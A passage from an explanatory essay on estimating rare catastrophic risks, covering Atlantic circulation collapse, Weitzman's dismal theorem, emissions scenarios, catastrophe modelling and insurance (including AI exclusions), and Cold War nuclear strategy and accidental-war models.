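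The direct record is too short to settle the matter. With 20 yearly averages, the typical error in an estimated autocorrelation of 0.5 is about 0.19, so a rise to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

Critical slowing down can also fail as a warning when the data are perfect. A large random disturbance may tip a system whose stability has not declined. The IPCC notes that the theory works best when conditions change slowly, whereas greenhouse gases are building up so fast that the ocean lags behind. Research at Utrecht University, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026), suggests that the AMOC may have no fixed temperature limit, because its collapse could depend on how fast the planet warms.

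Climate models give conflicting results on whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will collapse, partly because researchers define collapse differently. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that the AMOC weakened but survived in 34 models under extreme conditions, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that in simulations extended beyond 2100, the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 per cent of high-emission runs and 25 per cent of low-emission runs. A weak current driven by southern winds could count as survival in the first study and still leave Europe without most of the heat the circulation now brings.

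Sixty-one experts met in June 2026 to review the evidence on a possible collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). In *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report that the participants broadly agreed the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, but not on whether it has already weakened. The participants also thought the evidence for total collapses in the distant past was less robust than scientists once believed. They judged statistical warning signs "not yet fit for purpose", partly because of the risk of false alarms. This is a good reason to distrust the predicted dates of collapse, but it doesn't show that the AMOC is safe.

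### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists usually decide how much to spend on preventing climate change by comparing the cost with the expected benefit. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that catastrophic outcomes can make this calculation fail, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. An extra meal is worth more to someone who is starving, so he used a standard formula in which the value of an extra unit rises as people get poorer. If c is future consumption as a share of today's, the expected value is

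β × E[c^(−η)]

Here β is a discount for time, η measures aversion to risk, and E is the average over all possible futures. If η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of its original level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

The average then depends on how quickly the probability of such losses declines. Weitzman assumed that the logarithm of c follows a bell curve of unknown width. Because the width must be estimated from limited data, it could be much greater than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a power-law tail.

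Suppose that each doubling of the logarithmic loss makes it eight times less likely. A fall to a hundredth is double the logarithmic loss of a fall to a tenth, so it is eight times less likely, but it makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. The next doubling, a fall to a ten-thousandth, is eight times less likely again, but the value of an extra unit rises by a further factor of 10,000. The total therefore grows without limit, and people should apparently sacrifice almost everything they have for the future.

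Weitzman did not recommend this. He capped the possible loss, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, which makes the answer finite. But the answer rises without limit as the cap is raised, so a cost–benefit analysis may depend mostly on the cap, which nobody knows how to choose.

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied the same year that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently heavy and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. That second assumption implies that people would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of a killer asteroid, which they do not. This is much the same objection as Pascal's mugging.

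Nordhaus also argued that people can learn and change course. In his model, a catastrophe required high climate sensitivity, damage that rose steeply with temperature, and governments that failed to respond. The argument is reasonable for gradual warming, which people can observe and slow down, but weaker for an AMOC collapse, which experts cannot reliably predict and which might be impossible to reverse in time.

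Nordhaus was right that an infinite answer reflects the choice of formula more than anything about the climate. Weitzman's more modest point still holds, because two economists can agree about the most likely warming and still reach very different conclusions if they treat the tail of the distribution differently.

### The dispute over very high emissions

The chance of extreme warming depends on both how much carbon dioxide people emit and how the climate responds. For years, many studies of severe climate change used a scenario called RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, in which coal use grows greatly. Its designers meant it as the high end of possible emissions, but researchers and journalists often called it "business as usual".

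In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading, because coal use was no longer growing as the scenario assumed. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1 per cent, and that the scenario was still useful for planning to mid-century. Both points could be true, since most scenarios stay close together for the first 15 years and separate later.

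The new scenarios for the Seventh Assessment, published in 2026, leave out emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, a scenario from the old set. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the two sets using the same simple climate model. The highest new scenario, in which governments abandon their current climate policies, leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. SSP5-8.5 leads to 4.7°C, with about twice the total carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100. The scenario designers call the old high emissions "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions trends.

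Warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of that difference to progress in cutting emissions. The rest is there because that scenario was never particularly likely.

The designers assign no probabilities to the new scenarios and accept that emissions could fall outside the scenarios' range. Even if emissions stay within that range, strong feedbacks or a high climate sensitivity could cause extreme warming. If current policies continue, Hausfather estimates a 3 per cent chance of reaching 4°C of warming by 2100 and a 25 per cent chance by 2150. In the highest new scenario, the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 is about 60 per cent.

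The figures in the British storyline of enhanced global warming come from simulations based on RCP8.5. Arnell and colleagues gave two other ways to reach the same warming, neither of which requires a boom in coal: high climate sensitivity, and the release of carbon from thawing permafrost or dying forests. But in the highest new scenario, the top of the 5–95 per cent range for 2100 is only 4.4°C. Warming well above 4°C by then would now need an unusually strong climate response as well as high emissions.

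## Catastrophe models and insurance without a loss history

A climate storyline can leave out probabilities, but an insurer that covers houses against hurricanes must estimate how often storms will damage them, and how badly, to set a premium. For car crashes and house fires, insurers base this estimate on past claims. For disasters too rare to have produced enough claims, they use catastrophe models, which simulate many events that have not happened.

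### The four modules

NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide for American insurance regulators, divides a catastrophe model into four modules. The hazard module holds a catalogue of simulated events, each with a yearly rate, a path and a strength, and calculates the wind speed or water depth at each place an event reaches. The exposure module lists each insured building's location, construction and value. The vulnerability module uses curves to convert wind speed into damage for each type of building. The financial module applies the terms of each policy to calculate how much the insurer pays.

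As an invented example, suppose a simulated hurricane brings winds of 130 miles per hour to a wooden house worth $200,000. If the curve for such houses gives 20 per cent damage at that speed, the repairs cost $40,000. If the owner must pay the first $5,000, the insurer pays $35,000. The model repeats the calculation for every insured building and every simulated storm.

Simulation helps most where the historical record is misleading. No major hurricane made landfall in Georgia in the twentieth century, though several struck neighbouring Florida and South Carolina. No physical reason explains the difference, so an insurer that relied on Georgia's own record would have charged too little. The modelling company RMS dealt with this by simulating 100,000 years of hurricanes, using real storms and the physics of how they form, and many of the simulated storms hit Georgia (Lewis 2007, *In Nature's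 Casino*).

### Average annual loss and the exceedance curve

Suppose a catalogue contains only three kinds of event, with losses in millions of dollars:

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 67 |
| Severe | 0.004 | 50 | 0.2 | 1 in 200 |
| Extreme | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 |

The average annual loss is the sum of the fourth column, 0.5, or $500,000 a year. An insurer that charged exactly this much would break even in the long run, before paying its staff and other costs. The last column gives three points on the exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount in a year. Insurers use the curve to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy. (Reinsurers are companies that insure insurers.)

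If the rate of the extreme event doubles to 0.002, the average annual loss rises to 0.7, an increase of 40 per cent. A century of claims would give insurers little evidence of the change, because the chance that the record contains no extreme event is 90 per cent at the lower rate and 82 per cent at the higher one. The premium therefore depends heavily on a rate that insurers can't check against their own experience.

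### Hurricane Andrew

Few insurers relied on these models before 24 August 1992, when Hurricane Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of Miami. Karen Clark, founder of the modelling company Applied Insurance Research, told clients within hours that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Lewis reports that people at the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought the total could not be more than $6 billion, and one underwriter asked how much "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" could cost.

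Insurers had not been tracking the location and value of the buildings they covered. In *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, Clark explains that insurers estimated possible losses from the premiums they collected, which had grown more slowly than the value of the property they insured. Florida's population had doubled between 1970 and 1990, during a lull in hurricanes, so past claims reflected a period with fewer storms and less property to damage.

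The final bill for Andrew was $15.5 billion, more than all the insurance premiums ever collected in Dade County, where it struck. Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* (2022) counts eight insurers that became insolvent after the storm and three more the following year. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites a count of at least 16. The largest American home insurer, State Farm Fire and Casualty, lost $4 billion, and its parent company had to rescue it. The second largest, Allstate, paid out $1.9 billion. According to the IPCC's *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*, that was $500 million more than its Florida business had earned in 53 years.

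Insurers soon adopted the models. Investors set up eight new reinsurers in Bermuda, which had no claims history of their own but could use models to set prices.

Clark's estimate was impressive, but she knew the storm's path and strength when she made it. Its accuracy supports the parts of the model that deal with property and damage, but does not test the part that estimates how often such storms occur.

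In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992), Clark argued that Andrew was not a freak storm and that insurers should expect losses of this size increasingly often. She was right about the losses, but the storm itself was rare. Forecasters later upgraded it to Category 5, and only four hurricanes are known to have hit the mainland United States at that strength since 1900. Most of the growth in losses came from building on the coast. Insurance Journal estimates that the same storm on the same track would now cause $70 billion to $100 billion in losses, and more than $200 billion if it hit Miami directly.

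### What the models missed in Katrina

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina passed east of New Orleans. Within hours the three main modelling companies estimated insured losses of at most $26.5 billion. The city's levees then broke, and insurers lost more than $40 billion. One of the companies, RMS, had simulated 100,000 years of storms, and none that struck so far from New Orleans had made the levees fail. Running more simulations would not have helped, because the model left out this kind of failure, like a fault tree that lacks a branch.

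The storm also wiped out investors in a catastrophe bond called Kamp Re. Buyers of such a bond receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. RMS had put the chance of a total loss at 1.08 per cent. One loss at those odds could be bad luck, so the model's failure to simulate the flood is stronger evidence that the model was faulty than the bond's loss is.

Before Katrina, RMS had expected a catastrophe of that size once in 40 years. Seven months after the storm, it revised its estimate to once in 20 years, because a panel of scientists had concluded that warm seas were making hurricanes stronger and more frequent. Rating agencies, which use the models to judge whether insurers can pay their claims, responded by requiring the industry to raise another $82 billion.

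### Berliner's criteria

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $100,000 claim. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and if the claims are independent, the number will typically vary by only about ten. If a single event would trigger every policy, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion.

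Independence is part of the first of nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982 for deciding whether private companies can insure a risk. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, group them into actuarial, market and social conditions. The table lists the criteria with a case that strains each one:

| Criterion | What it requires | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
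| Randomness | Independent losses with probabilities that insurers can estimate | Terrorists choose their targets |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that the insurer could survive | A nuclear meltdown near a city |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per event | AI claims, which range from hundreds of dollars to over a billion |
| Loss exposure | Enough events each year | Nuclear accidents |
| Information | Customers who don't know much more about the risk than the insurer | A company's computer security |
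| Premium | A price that covers the risk and that customers will pay | Earthquakes in California |
| Cover limits | Limits high enough to be useful | AI policies that stop at $25 million |
| Public policy | No reward for harmful behaviour | Ransoms paid to hackers |
| Law | Permission to cover the loss | Some fines |

A risk can fail a criterion and still be insurable. Hurricane losses are far from independent, since one storm hits thousands of houses, but reinsurers can partly offset a loss in Florida with premiums from Japan and Europe. Reinsurers also have a long record of storms and understand the physics well.

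### Terrorism and cyberattacks

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial property policies without charging separately for it. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion, and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. Insurers could not determine the right price from a record of past attacks, since statisticians' estimates of the chance of an attack that size over four decades range from almost nothing to about a third.

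More data would not have fully solved the problem, because terrorists respond to defences. Guards at one building may lead an attacker to choose another, whereas a hurricane's path does not depend on how well buildings are protected. Insurers can still model the damage from a bomb of a given size at a given address and limit how many policies they sell nearby, but they know much less about how often to expect such an attack.

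The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002, requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to paying part of the cost of a very large attack. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, provided that losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Neither the insurer nor the government has to pay for losses above $100 billion a year. An insurer can therefore calculate its worst case, even if nobody can estimate the probability of an attack. Britain had created a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market.

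Cyber insurers have far more incidents to study. Biener and colleagues found 994 cyber losses in a database of 22,075 operational losses reported between 1971 and 2009. They still concluded that a shortage of data, losses that tend to occur together and poor information about customers' security were holding back the market. Old incidents also predict new ones poorly when hackers change their methods and companies change their software.

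Computers in different countries can fail together if they run the same program. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines around the world. Covering different regions helps a reinsurer spread hurricane risk, but it offers little protection against this kind of failure.

Insurers had also covered cyber losses by accident, through ordinary policies that did not mention them. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 exposed this "silent cyber" risk, Lloyd's required its members to state whether a policy covered such losses. A separate market for cyber insurance already existed, but it took about 20 years to mature.

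### Why disagreement raises the price

Models of the same hazard often produce different estimates. Lewis reports that three companies estimated what a 1926 hurricane would cost if it struck modern Miami, and got $63 billion, $80 billion and $106 billion. Insurers dislike uncertainty about a probability, which economists call "ambiguity".

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for houses that might suffer $100,000 of damage from a flood, hurricane or fire. In one version, two modelling firms agreed that the yearly chance was 1 per cent. In another, they agreed only on a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent. In a third, one firm said 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. Average one-year premiums were about 25 per cent higher for the agreed range than for the agreed figure, and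 30 per cent higher when the firms disagreed. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant.

Part of this increase may be arithmetic. Someone with no dislike of ambiguity who used the midpoint of 0.5 and 2 per cent, which is 1.25 per cent, would also charge 25 per cent more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found an effect, but they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 when their figures imply $1,250. The median premiums are more convincing evidence of an effect, because they were 50 to 92.5 per cent higher under ambiguity.

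Fear of bankruptcy gives insurers a good reason to charge more for ambiguous risks. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, found that actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers were all averse to ambiguity, and that concern about insolvency affected their prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer must hold enough capital to cover any loss with a yearly chance above 1 per cent. If experts agree that a $100 million loss has a 0.8 per cent chance, the insurer needs no extra capital and the expected cost is $800,000 a year. If half the experts say 0.4 per cent and half say 1.2 per cent, the average is the same, but a cautious insurer will hold the $100 million. If that capital costs 5 per cent a year, the yearly price rises by $5 million.

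### Layered liability for nuclear plants

American insurers faced an extreme case of ambiguity in the 1950s, when utilities wanted to build nuclear plants, which had no accident record. The insurers pooled their resources and offered at most $60 million of liability cover per plant, less than a hundredth of the damage estimated in WASH-740, the government's worst-case study.

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the private insurance and capped total liability at the sum, $560 million. Insurers could calculate their maximum loss, and utilities knew they would not face unlimited claims after an accident. The public bore the risk of losses beyond the cap.

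In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's layer with money from the industry. Each large plant now buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors split the excess afterwards, up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. For a $5 billion accident, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay about $47 million per reactor.

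Collecting payment after an accident is a clever way to insure without a loss history, because nobody has to estimate the probability in advance. It also gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. However, utilities pay nothing for the part of the risk above the cap. The Fukushima accident has cost well over $100 billion, so if a similar one happened in the United States, Congress would have to decide who paid most of the cost.

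### AI exclusions and new cover

Generative AI also has a short loss record. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies Berliner's insurability criteria and finds the most serious problems in the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information insurers have about their customers. It also reports a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90 per cent saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it.

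Many existing policies already covered AI losses without mentioning them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional clause that excludes injury, property damage and certain other claims arising from generative AI. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers are narrowing several kinds of policy separately, which may leave a company without coverage for a particular loss.

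CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Approval does not oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own.

A few companies sell AI insurance. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. This shortfall is easier to insure than general liability because the insurer can test the system and define the loss beforehand. Armilla covers mistakes such as false output up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025. That year, another developer, Anthropic, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright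 case.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies on what insurers state publicly, so it does not show which claims they would pay. It concludes that most of the threats resemble familiar risks, and that the clearest new problem is that many companies depend on the same few AI models. If 10,000 insured companies use one model to screen job applicants, a single defect could produce 10,000 discrimination claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has described this kind of loss as the one insurers cannot afford.

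CSIS argues that AI is worse than cyber risk in this respect, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. The CrowdStrike failure shows that this contrast is weaker than CSIS suggests. Shared models may still make simultaneous losses across companies more common, and harder to notice if the model keeps running while giving bad answers.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear industry's. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) favours preparing a government backstop but points out that the nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors in known places, where an accident would be obvious. With AI, officials would have to decide whether thousands of scattered losses had the same cause.

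### What insurance prices reveal

Lewis found that traders who sold cover against extreme market falls independently charged about four to five times the expected loss. Although their agreement suggests that prices contain some shared judgement, most of such a price is payment for bearing the risk. Some people treat insurance prices as a good measure of risk because an insurer that guesses too low loses money, but a buyer who took such a price as the expected loss would overestimate the danger several times over.

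Prices also change when the hazard stays the same. According to Lewis, insurers charged five times as much for catastrophe cover right after Hurricane Andrew, then cut prices almost to their old level after a few quiet years. Insurers and rating agencies also rely on the same few models, so prices may agree only because they are based on the same assumptions.

Because an insurer can go bankrupt, its prices can leave out the part of a loss it could not pay. If the insurer with the three kinds of event has only $50 million to lose, its owners lose $50 million in the $200 million extreme event and leave the rest unpaid. Their average annual loss is therefore $350,000 instead of $500,000. Doubling the rate of the extreme event raises their average annual loss by $50,000, while the total average loss, including unpaid claims, rises by $200,000. Capital requirements reduce this problem but do not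 remove it. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) reports that the insurers bankrupted by Hurricane Andrew left $400 million in claims unpaid.

A government backstop has the same effect if the insurer does not pay for it in full. After Katrina, Florida sold catastrophe cover at about a sixth of the market price. This price reflected a political promise rather than the risk of storms, and it encouraged people to live in dangerous places.

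A refusal to sell cover is even harder to interpret. Insurers may exclude AI because they expect large losses, because they cannot estimate the losses, or because one bad year could ruin them. The exclusions are good evidence that insurers lack confidence in their estimates, but weak evidence that AI is more dangerous than the risks they do cover. The price of cover against a catastrophe that killed everyone would not be evidence of the risk, because nobody would be left to claim and an insurer could sell the policy cheaply however likely the catastrophe was.

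## How nuclear strategists reasoned about a war that never happened

In the 1960s Alain Enthoven, the civilian head of the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis, advised the American government on plans for nuclear war. When an Air Force officer was sceptical of his advice, Enthoven replied, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have" (Michaels, 2024, *Politically unthinkable*).

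Herman Kahn, one of the best-known civilian strategists, made a similar argument in 1965, in a passage that Wilson (2013) quotes in *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons*. Kahn acknowledged the two bombs dropped on Japan, but thought nuclear war was so far from anyone's experience that historical analogies were of little use and strategists had to rely on "abstract and analytical considerations".

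### Where to keep the bombers

Many of these strategists worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that the Air Force funded. One of their tools was systems analysis, which compares whole alternatives by their combined costs and effects.

In the early 1950s a RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter studied where to base American bombers. Bases near the Soviet Union made missions shorter and cheaper, but they were easier for Soviet bombers to reach. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) worked out how a base's distances from its targets, the best places to enter Soviet airspace, its supplies, and the points where an attack on it could begin together affected costs and losses, including bombers destroyed on the ground.

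Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same budget buys 1,000 bombers at overseas bases or 600 at home, because bombers based at home need expensive refuelling. If a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of the bombers overseas and 20 per cent of those at home, 200 would survive overseas and 480 at home. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling. A later RAND summary called vulnerability overseas the "most critical soft spot" of the time.

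The method worked well because engineers could measure or calculate most of the inputs, and nobody had to estimate how likely a Soviet attack was. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of RAND's war games, cites the historian Ron Robin's view that Wohlstetter never really believed an attack was probable.

### Schelling on fear and risk

The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how two countries that both prefer peace might still end up at war. If striking first is better than being struck, each side may attack because it fears that the other is about to. Because a frightened country is more likely to attack, each side's fear also increases the other's.

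A simple model shows how the fear can multiply. Suppose that in a crisis, each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus k times the chance that the other side will attack. If the two sides are alike and judge each other correctly, the chance p that either attacks satisfies

p = 0.01 + kp, so p = 0.01/(1 − k)

If k is 0.5, p is 2 per cent. If k is 0.9, p is 10 per cent, and if k reaches 0.99, both sides are certain to attack. The value of k is high when a first strike could destroy the other side's weapons. Missiles in underground silos or on submarines would survive such a strike, so neither side needs to rush to attack, which lowers k.

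Schelling also tried to explain how a country could make a believable threat when carrying it out would be suicidal. His answer, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can take a step, such as a naval blockade, that creates some risk of a war neither side would choose. Similarly, a passenger who starts rocking a boat may get their way, even though nobody would believe a threat to capsize it and drown everyone on board.

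This explains why governments take risks in a crisis, but it doesn't show them how large the risk is. It also makes a partial loss of control look useful. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman cites a 1995 report by US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The command advised that appearing potentially "out of control" could help deter an enemy.

### Kahn's ladder

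Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) arranged conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis with no violence to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything they have. The top 24 rungs were above what Kahn called the "no nuclear use" threshold. The ladder gave planners names for many kinds of war between peace and total destruction, and drew attention to points where the two sides might stop.

No country had ever reached the upper rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder, so he had to order them by judging which step seemed more extreme. A real opponent might order them differently or skip most of them.

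### War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions created competing versions of a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians simplified international politics into quantities they could analyse. The social scientists had players act as governments and respond to one another freely.

Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one session the American and Soviet players began by dropping hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. No one used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison, who wrote about it afterwards, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in their publications became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

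*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made the social scientists' players feel responsible for what they did. This explanation is plausible, but the games also had different players and rules, and a few sessions cannot show which of these caused the difference.

Later games also gave mixed results. Schelling ran games about the Berlin crisis of 1961 and found it extremely difficult to write a believable path to nuclear war. Carl Kaysen, who took part, recalled that whatever Schelling did as controller, "we damped it down". But Hellman cites American games that ended badly, including Proud Prophet in 1983 and another, described by the head of Strategic Command in 2018, that ended in global nuclear war.

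Michaels writes that when games did go nuclear, the designers had often stretched the scenario to meet their clients' demands. A game can reveal a misunderstanding that nobody had thought of, but the share of games that end in nuclear war is a poor estimate of the share of real crises that would.

### Deterrence, luck or neither

According to the theory of deterrence, nuclear weapons prevent war because no leader will risk retaliation. The 81 years without a nuclear attack fit this theory, but they also fit the view that deterrence is unreliable and people have been lucky, since a yearly risk of 1 per cent could easily have produced the same record.

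Nuclear weapons may also have had little to deter. In a chapter published by the Cato Institute, the historian Francis Gavin points out that after 1945 the Soviet Union was devastated and the United States had no interest in gaining territory, so they might not have fought even without nuclear weapons. He also thinks the Berlin and Cuban crises would have been unlikely without them, so the weapons may have created some of the danger they later helped to contain. Historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, and explaining why a war did not happen is even harder.

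Near misses provide more information than the absence of war alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that safeguards can create new ways for things to go wrong. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them.

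Two days later an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of ordinary ones. Hellman quotes Sagan's judgement that the only remaining control on the weapons was "the discipline of the individual pilots". The U-2 got away before the fighters met.

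Early-warning systems have also failed. In November 1979 a training tape made American screens show a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was false. Scouras notes in *Reflections* that in 1995 Russia briefly considered whether a Norwegian research rocket might be an American attack.

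Optimists such as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan for years, replied that few political aims are worth a nuclear war, so leaders back down long before starting one. The false alarms partly support this view, since nobody launched a missile. Michaels also cites Bruno Tertrais, who reviewed crises since 1945 and found threats, alerts and contingency plans but no evidence that any government intended to use nuclear weapons.

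As with damaged space shuttles that returned safely, it matters how many false alarms have passed without disaster. If there have been ten serious false alarms and no launch, the risk of a launch is probably below about 26 per cent per alarm. But even if the risk were 5 per cent per alarm, ten alarms would pass without a launch 60 per cent of the time.

How each alarm ended is more informative. In 1979 the Americans checked their other sensors and found no missiles, which is how the system should work. Petrov judged his alarm false partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. If the fault had shown hundreds, the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real.

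### Crises and wars as relevant experience

Michaels thinks Enthoven's retort was misleading. Nuclear powers have never fought each other with nuclear weapons, but nuclear states have been involved in dozens of wars and crises, and since 1945 their leaders have always chosen other means. The United States lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not use them to prevent its collapse. Michaels argues that a believable scenario must explain what would make leaders decide differently next time. Most scenarios omit this explanation, because planners want to know what to do once someone has decided to use nuclear weapons.

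Wilson objects that strategists also misread the one case they had. Japan's leaders first met to discuss surrender three days after Hiroshima, within hours of learning that the Soviet Union had attacked. American bombers had already burned dozens of Japanese cities, and Hiroshima ranked only seventeenth by the share of the city destroyed. Other historians think the atomic bombs mattered more, but the dispute weakens any theory based on the idea that Hiroshima proved that destroying a city forces a government to give in.

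The archives also cast doubt on how well the strategists' theories described real policy. In 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a strategy of "flexible response", which called for more conventional forces in Europe, but Gavin found that McNamara was a leading advocate of bringing American troops home. About a decade later, a later defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was stunned to find that the war plans still called for a massive nuclear strike.

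These are good reasons to study crises as well as theory, but Michaels's argument covers only deliberate use, because he assumes that a country's leaders would have to make a conscious decision. In October 1962, neither the American nor the Soviet government had decided to use nuclear weapons when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain thought that war might have started and ordered the crew to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him down.

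### A fault tree for accidental war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) used the methods of reactor engineers to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because a false alarm led it to believe that the other had attacked.

In the American system, a signal from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators check whether it is real. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to launch. Data from 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 false alarms a year at the lowest level, and either zero or two a year at the next.

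The model assumes that leaders normally want confirmation from both satellites and radar, but that in a crisis they might act on one unexplained alarm. If operators take y minutes on average to resolve a false alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y). To illustrate with invented times, if y is 2 minutes, the chance is 0.7 per cent when leaders have ten minutes and 8 per cent when they have five. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, about eight alarms would occur in a 20-day crisis. The chance that at least one of them is not resolved in time is about 5 per cent with ten minutes to decide and 50 per cent with five.

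Missiles from a nearby submarine arrive sooner than missiles from another continent, so keeping submarines further away would give leaders more time. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of an accidental war with and without this change:

| When a false alarm could cause a launch | Mean | Median | 90% interval | Median if both countries move their submarines away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
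| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% | 0.3% |
| Only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% | 0.03% |

The intervals are very wide, partly because nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch after a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues estimated this probability using the reasoning behind Laplace's rule, which gives an average of a third after one case with no launch and a twelfth after ten. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting assumption, and they advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values. The finding that moving submarines reduces the risk is more reliable than the estimate of the total risk, because extra time to check an alarm should help whatever the exact risk is.

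The model also covers only one way a war could start. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, describes 14 interrelated scenarios, including deliberate first strikes and conventional wars that escalate.

### Hellman's 1 per cent a year

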